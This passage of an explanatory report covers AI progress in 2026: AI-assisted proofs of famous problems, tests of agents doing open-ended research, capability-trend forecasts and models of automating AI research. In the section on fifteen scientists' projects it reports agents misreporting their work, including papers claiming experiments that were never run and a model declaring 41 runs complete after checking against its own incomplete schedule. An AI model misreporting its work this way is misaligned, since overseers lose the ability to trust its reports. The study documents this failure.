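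Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI to extend the same strategy. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work with its models. OpenAI denies seeing that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Some mathematicians thought the proof still lacked something. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said AI wasn't yet making the leaps of creativity that produce new mathematics. Two months later, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that week's results by how well people had "digested" them, and put a human-readable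 proof for the Euler equations first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but produced a new result on a related question.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the successful attempt. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, making dozens of advances that amazed him.

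The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false result. Nobody has yet written a version for people to read. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage", but says that much of it may turn out to be unnecessary.

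This is the best evidence so far against the abstraction barrier, the idea that models can't form new concepts. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many ideas that people had already toyed with. He says the ideas in the full proof looked "completely different" at first glance.

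It is unclear from a first look whether the proof contains new concepts, and Alpöge supplied some of the starting ideas. A defender of the barrier could also argue that connecting existing fields is easier than inventing a new kind of explanation. But it is no longer plausible that AI can do only the routine parts of mathematics. After this result, predictions of what AI can't do also deserve less trust. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

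### Results on many problems

The famous problems that AI has solved may just be the ones that suited it, so its results on long lists of problems are a useful check. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. The others needed human readers to check them, and OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

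Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed *c* above zero for which every method's running time grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*). The new algorithm is faster than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* above zero, but it may still be too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

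OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a refutation. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People evidently understood this result much faster than they have understood the Riemann proof.

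Physics calculations have no equivalent of Lean, but experts can compare final answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had first marked several of these answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

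Progress has been more limited on elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank measures how many independent solutions it has among whole numbers and fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique from 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and no finite list of record-setting curves can prove that they don't.

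### The shadow evaluations

In all of this work, people could say in advance what would count as an answer. Much research is less definite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on two such projects, using questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for the conference. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation". The agent can't find the answer online because the paper is unpublished. The reviewer has already spent months on the question.

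The "Personas" project investigated whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" project required an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when changes in the data made the model less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for experiments, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. The agents could check their budgets and the clock at any time, hand work to subagents and request reviews from other AI systems. The human reviewers gave these scores.

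| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers were impressed by the literature searches and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

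The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses met difficulties. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five, having tested only one of the three it had listed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model doesn't help. Its reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

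The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Neither agent spent half its model budget, and R&D World reports totals of $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

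Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the original software had caused the poor results. This agent found more realistic data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

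Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores and the similar failures in each run make bad luck a less likely explanation. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they read the agents' records. They disclosed this, and released the reviews and many of the records. The instructions may also have contributed to the poor results, since each agent had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that it had failed.

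Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. That didn't happen, so even specialists had underestimated the agents on the engineering half of the work.

### Fifteen questions from working scientists

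A larger test used newer models and found similar problems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for following up their own papers. The 15 projects covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and needed only computer experiments. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine models received these conditions, the original papers, and the code and data, and had no time limit.

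A paper counted as valid only if it met every condition for honesty, completeness and scientific success. None of the 135 papers did.

| Model | Honesty conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers meeting every honesty condition | Papers meeting at least 90% of success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
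| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Three open-weight models | 54–65% | 44–53% | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Strict marking partly explains the complete failure, because 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan. False claims are harder to excuse, and 68 papers reported work that the agent hadn't done. Some of these claims may have been honest mistakes. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked its work against that schedule and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

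Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts. In 58, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or finished. In 34, it identified a requirement it hadn't met but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of meeting it. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead over the other models is uncertain.

The scientists had already chosen the research directions, so the agents couldn't have failed by picking dull or hopeless questions. Poor taste in questions can't be the whole problem, because the agents also failed to judge their own results and to persist when a method fell short.

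Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested the newest public models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to choose the best of several drafts might not help much.

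These are one organisation's standards, and a score of 82% suggests that much of the work was useful. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is a reason not to use those scores to judge how well AI does open-ended work.

### Why AI might be better at proofs than papers

Training methods offer a simple explanation. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. A program can score proofs, and developers can keep supplying new problems. Scoring a research paper takes far longer. If an expert needs two days to review each paper, 100,000 papers would take 200,000 working days, or about 800 years for one person.

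The scores would also be unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A model trained on such decisions would often learn from chance outcomes. The value of a research direction may not be clear for years, which is too late to help train the next model.

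Genewein and colleagues expect AI to be hard to evaluate above human level. A similar problem arises below human level in open-ended research, because people can recognise a bad paper but not quickly or cheaply enough to train a model on their judgments.

AI reviewers might score papers more cheaply than human experts. In the shadow evaluations, they raised many of the same objections as the experts, although they listed fatal flaws next to minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to rapid progress through reinforcement learning. They couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Training against a poor reviewer could teach a model to write papers that only look good.

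Training a model on results that can be checked at the end can also improve its judgement about the earlier steps. No program can check whether a mathematician has chosen a promising approach, but training on many completed proofs can strengthen the habits that lead to good choices. Some results in AI research can be checked too, such as whether a change to a training method improves a model's test scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. *Understanding AI*, however, raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code.

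The TabPFN project is evidence against Yudkowsky's view, at least for the models of mid-2026. Researchers can measure how well an alarm works, so the agent could have tested its ideas properly. It didn't, because a proper test required choosing realistic data and a fair comparison, and the agent chose badly. For many research questions, designing the test is a large part of the work.

A lack of training signal doesn't explain every failure either. In *Into the Unknown*, most agents left out some of the files the scientists wanted, even though the agents had been told which files to include and a simple program could have checked that they existed.

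### Other explanations

Developers may have spent little effort on training models for long research projects. If so, open-ended research is neglected rather than naturally hard for AI, and directed training should bring quick gains. Developers could train models using lists of conditions like the scientists', which break the vague question of whether a paper is good into many smaller ones that an AI judge can answer. Claude drafted the lists and the scientists made 112 edits across all 15, so the lists take much less work to produce than 15 research projects. The large rise in honesty between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also suggests that training can fix some of these failures.

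Even so, a project that runs for six days and receives one score gives a model much less to learn from than thousands of short problems over the same period. A list of conditions also works only after a scientist has chosen a direction and decided what success would look like.

Weak memory over long tasks explains some failures better than others. The shadow-evaluation agents broke the page limit, for example, and Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions as the software summarised their earlier work. But the decision to stop exploring after five hours came near the start, so weak memory is a poor explanation for it. A software fault made the TabPFN agent restart 14 times with only its files and a short summary, and the Personas agent five times, but Kirgis and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in both runs. The group of agents that solved Navier–Stokes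 exchanged 2.7 million messages, far more than any model can process at once, so length alone doesn't stop AI from completing a project when it can recognise success.

The age of the models matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 wasn't the strongest model even in mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Their pilot runs without extended reasoning were worse than the main ones, which suggests that better models would do better. Newer models did meet more of the conditions in *Into the Unknown*. But GPT-6 Astra missed the scientists' targets on nine of its 15 projects, the same number as Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison may be unfair to Astra, since a paper with false claims can appear to meet a target. Lee and colleagues also compared different projects by the same model and found no link between the time it spent and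 the conditions it met, though harder projects may have taken longer.

The strongest systems haven't faced these tests. OpenAI describes the model that solved Navier–Stokes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders haven't been able to give it an open-ended research project. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost of that proof at several million dollars, about a thousand times the budget of a shadow evaluation. Agents that left most of their money unspent probably wouldn't have succeeded with a larger budget alone, but a stronger model might have used it better.

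News of the mathematical results also leaves out most of the failures. An agent with the 9% success rate of OpenAI's October batch would fail on two research questions in a row more than 80% of the time, and on all 15 of the scientists' projects almost a quarter of the time. But mathematicians had been unable to solve many of the problems in that batch, while human researchers answered the two NeurIPS questions within months. Relative to how hard the work is for people, AI is therefore weaker at open-ended research than the success rates suggest.

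People also made several decisions in the Navier–Stokes project that the shadow-evaluation agents would probably have made badly. OpenAI's staff saw that the Euler result was promising, dropped the other Millennium problems and moved those agents to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann proof. If AI needs people to make only a few such decisions in each project, its poor judgement might slow AI research much less than premise 3 implies, because one researcher could direct many projects. It would be harder for one researcher to direct many projects like those at the national laboratories, where scientists had chosen the direction in advance and would still have had to check almost everything the agents wrote.

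## Whether capability growth is slowing

A stall near human level should eventually show up in measurements, whatever its cause. None of the broad measures had shown one by the end of November 2026. This is weaker evidence against a coming stall than it sounds, because growth can look normal until shortly before it flattens.

### The early part of an S-curve

Sceptics often reply to charts of rapid AI progress that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees but objects that this can't be used to predict when growth will start to flatten.

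The standard S-curve is the logistic. If a quantity *x* has a ceiling *K*, it grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

where *r* is the rate it would have without a ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than a pure exponential. The table shows what happens to a quantity that doubles every four months when it is far below its ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling | Current doubling time | Timing |
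|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 14 months before the 10% mark |
| 10% | 4.4 months | – |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months after the 10% mark |
| 50% | 8 months | 13 months after |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months after |

Such a trend could go from apparently normal to nearly flat in about two years. At 10% of its ceiling, the curve is only about 10% below the exponential, and AI measurements are far too rough to detect that difference. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data, partly because tiny differences in the early points can produce very different ceilings.

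### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. In the best fit, growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

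That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on a 170-minute horizon counts more than ten times as much as a 100% error on a five-minute horizon. The last few models therefore determine most of the curve, and a few points that rise in a roughly straight line fit the middle of an S-curve well.

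A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which the fit places in June 2025. METR's estimates for models released just before and after that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 for xAI's Grok 4, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had an estimate of 289 minutes, though with a very wide margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and the bottom of its range was 8.5 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but a 55% higher ceiling would still be only about five hours. The single S-curve therefore stopped fitting the data within months.

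The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two parts, the base model and the reasoning that developers add through further training, each following its own S-curve. The estimated turning point is November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of successive S-curves can look like continuous exponential growth until the last one flattens. In the simplest case, where the curves are equally steep, growth loses an equal share of its original speed each time one flattens. But the horizon grew faster after 2024, so reasoning must have improved more steeply than base models had.

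This two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from that spring don't test it. After that, continued progress depends on another advance as large as reasoning arriving in time, and Ge and colleagues say whether it will can't be determined from the data. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and fit only past data. A later conference version is more confidently titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still puts the single curve's turning point in the past.

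### The measured trends

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated how quickly the 50% horizon had been doubling, after expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

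The first row uses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR didn't retest. Growth sped up on both sets of tasks, but the size of the change depends on which tasks METR included. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

Some of the acceleration in time horizons may come from the scale itself, which measures tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and models crossed this easier range over the next two years. But growth stayed fast after that. Claude 3.7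 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. That is at least four doublings in 13 months, all in the range where longer tasks really are harder for AI.

METR's chart ended there because its suite has too few tasks long enough to test such a model. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth models to METR's data. All four fit past results equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

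Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI dates a faster trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from early 2024. A rough check using the scale's two fixed points suggests that this trend has lasted. The index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 17 points a year. In the 16 months since then, the best score has risen to 173, which is again about 17 points a year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which also counts against a slowdown.

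These measures all depend mainly on tasks with clear answers, so records of real work are a valuable check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

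Even if AI capabilities are growing more slowly than benchmarks imply, they still seem to be growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success (successes per failure) roughly tripled in those seven months. Researchers may have learned to hand over more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved, but a change this large is hard to reconcile with a stall.

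### Three earlier predictions

In late 2024, news reports said that scaling had hit a wall, because larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. OpenAI had just shown another way to improve models with o1. By Lee's account, the best time horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The reports may still have been right about pre-training, since the two-part model of Ge and colleagues puts the turning point for base models in the same month as many of them. But later evidence suggests that making models larger probably still helps. Claude Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests to Todd that it is about five times larger.

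The disappointment with GPT-5 came from high expectations. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. Greenblatt concluded that the year's progress had involved no very large jumps, but also calculated that horizons were doubling faster than before, every 135 days compared with about 210 historically. METR's estimate of the horizon passed eight hours about six months later.

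Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, is the most careful of the three predictions because it explains why progress would slow. Ruthenis expected each larger pre-trained model to improve less than the one before, and reinforcement learning to do little outside domains where a program can easily check the answers. Progress towards AGI would then require a new approach, probably in the 2030s. Ruthenis also doubted that longer chains of reasoning would "solve" mathematics, but acknowledged that if they did, the essay's other predictions might fail too.

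AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 went far beyond what the essay predicted, though AI hasn't solved all of mathematics. The essay's claim about open-ended work has held up better, since agents still write poor research papers and succeed far less on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. But OpenAI's figures show steady improvement on this work too, whereas the essay predicted only a limited, one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Its main prediction, that AGI needs a new approach, could be disproved only if someone built AGI without one.

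### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
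| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, but still didn't expect a score of 97% until 2030. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they said would take six months typically took six to 18 months.

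Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, but his prediction of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. In a separate exercise, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

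The misses in the table are also not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that mistake would have been too low on nearly every benchmark. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected it. So forecasters were slow to accept a change of pace, but their past misses don't show that their forecasts are still too low today.

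A run of failed stall predictions has a similar weakness. If progress stalls in 2028, every earlier prediction of a stall will still have failed, just as it would have if no stall ever came. The length of the trend offers a crude starting point. Suppose the present is a random moment in the life of a trend that has lasted *T* years. The chance that it continues for at least another *t* years is then

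*T* / (*T* + *t*)

The faster trend is almost three years old. Based on its age alone, it has about a 60% chance of lasting two more years and a 50% chance of lasting three more. Forecasters should also consider what is known about the inputs that drive the trend.

### Money, chips and power

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They combine three yearly growth rates, which are about 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware, and 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which is rounded down to ten.

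Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Growing 2.5-fold a year for five years is almost a hundredfold increase, so a company that spends $30 billion on computing this year would have to spend nearly $3 trillion a year by the end of that period. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* also projects that the cost will reach trillions of dollars after 2030. Revenue has kept pace so far. Todd calculates that revenue at leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

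If spending stayed at its current level, the other two factors would remain. The last column below is based on the assumption that capability rises by the same amount every time effective compute doubles.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Pace of capability gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years | 100% |
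| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 62% |
| Hardware, with algorithms at half speed | 2.6-fold | 7.2 years | 39% |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 17 years | 17% |

Flat spending alone would therefore slow progress but not stall it. It might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and the third row allows for that. Only the last row, where algorithmic progress stops completely, comes close to a stall. The factors are uncertain, however. Genewein and colleagues cite some estimates that put algorithmic gains at about 6-fold a year, and at that rate effective compute would still grow 9-fold with flat spending. They also warn that capability could rise with effective compute at anything from the slow rate assumed here to a proportional one.

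A shortage of chips or electricity would have much the same effect as flat spending, because extra money would stop buying extra computing power. There were signs of scarcity in early 2026. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Genewein and colleagues still think a thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of the decade is credible, given current investment in power generation and very large data centres, though the present approach could reach its limits first.

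The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning has been an easy source of growth, but it may already be over. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of the computing budget, so developers could expand it much faster than the budget as a whole. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this would end in 2026 or 2027 and that the horizon would return to doubling every seven months. The later stages of training now use at least as much computing power as pre-training, so the slowdown should be starting, but the Epoch index shows no sign of it yet.

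### Text and expert data

Human writing is the input closest to running out. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. By a common rule of thumb, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of computing power, so it about doubles each year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Four more doublings would take that to 240 trillion in 2028, and people don't write nearly fast enough to supply that much.

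Developers have partly escaped this limit by having models produce their own training material, such as mathematics problems with solutions that a program has checked. This works much less well where checking requires an expert. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, as warning that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, his company needs specialists in such attacks, and the number it can hire is limited.

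A shortage of expert data fits the argument for a stall better than any other shortage. A lack of chips or money would slow every ability at once and could do so at any level of capability. A lack of expert data would mainly slow the abilities that AI still lacks, such as research taste, while AI kept improving at mathematics and code. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks many such small delays could add several years.

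Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects developers to get around the problem by making models learn from fewer examples. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such learning is possible. He also expects the market to "find a way". AI companies could spend more on data, since they pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for it but spend tens of billions on computing power. Money can buy more experts' time and more recordings, but it can't do much to shorten a research project that takes three years to produce results.

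## How much AI research must be automated before progress feeds itself

More expert data might eventually give AI the judgement it lacks. Until then, people have to supply that judgement, and according to premises 3 and 4, this makes AI's help too weak for progress to cross the gap. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how weak.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI takes over 90 days of the work and does it ten times as fast, while people do the other 10 days' work at their usual pace. The project now takes 19 days, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

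1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI unlimited in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less time than people need for their part. Automating 90% of the work therefore gives at most a tenfold speedup, and automating 95% gives at most a twentyfold one. Even with people still doing that last 5%, a decade of progress at the present pace could take as little as six months.

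The share in the formula refers to research time, not general capability. An AI that lacked only 5% of general capability could still leave people to do 40% of AI research, if choosing experiments and interpreting results took up that much of a researcher's time. The limit would then be 2.5 rather than 20, which makes Premise 4 much easier to defend.

The formula also holds only if computers can run experiments as fast as the AI requests them. If experiments fill 30 of the project's 100 days and nothing can shorten them, the project can go at most about 3.3 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

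Another assumption is that every project needs the same mix of tasks, however cheap some of them become. A laboratory with almost free AI labour might instead run 50 careful small studies where it used to rely on a senior researcher's hunch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. With unlimited AI labour, the cap becomes

(1 / (1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − *e*))

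where *e* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. When *e* is 0, no substitution is possible and the cap is the same as before. When *e* is 0.5, automating 95% of the work raises the cap from 20 to 400. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which comes from a model of automation across the economy, so nobody knows whether it holds inside an AI laboratory.

The mix of work can also change in a way that favours people. Researchers may keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "expanding pie" model. People's share of the work might then stay at 20% even after AI has taken over everything they do today.

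### From acceleration to self-amplification

Progress feeds itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one. A fixed twentyfold speedup doesn't meet this condition. Research would be faster at first, then slow down as good ideas became harder to find.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this condition as a reproduction number:

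*R* = *χa* / *σ*

- *a* is the gain, meaning how much a small increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- *χ* is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that actually reaches the next system. Failed tests and long waits for human review reduce it.
- *σ* is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances.

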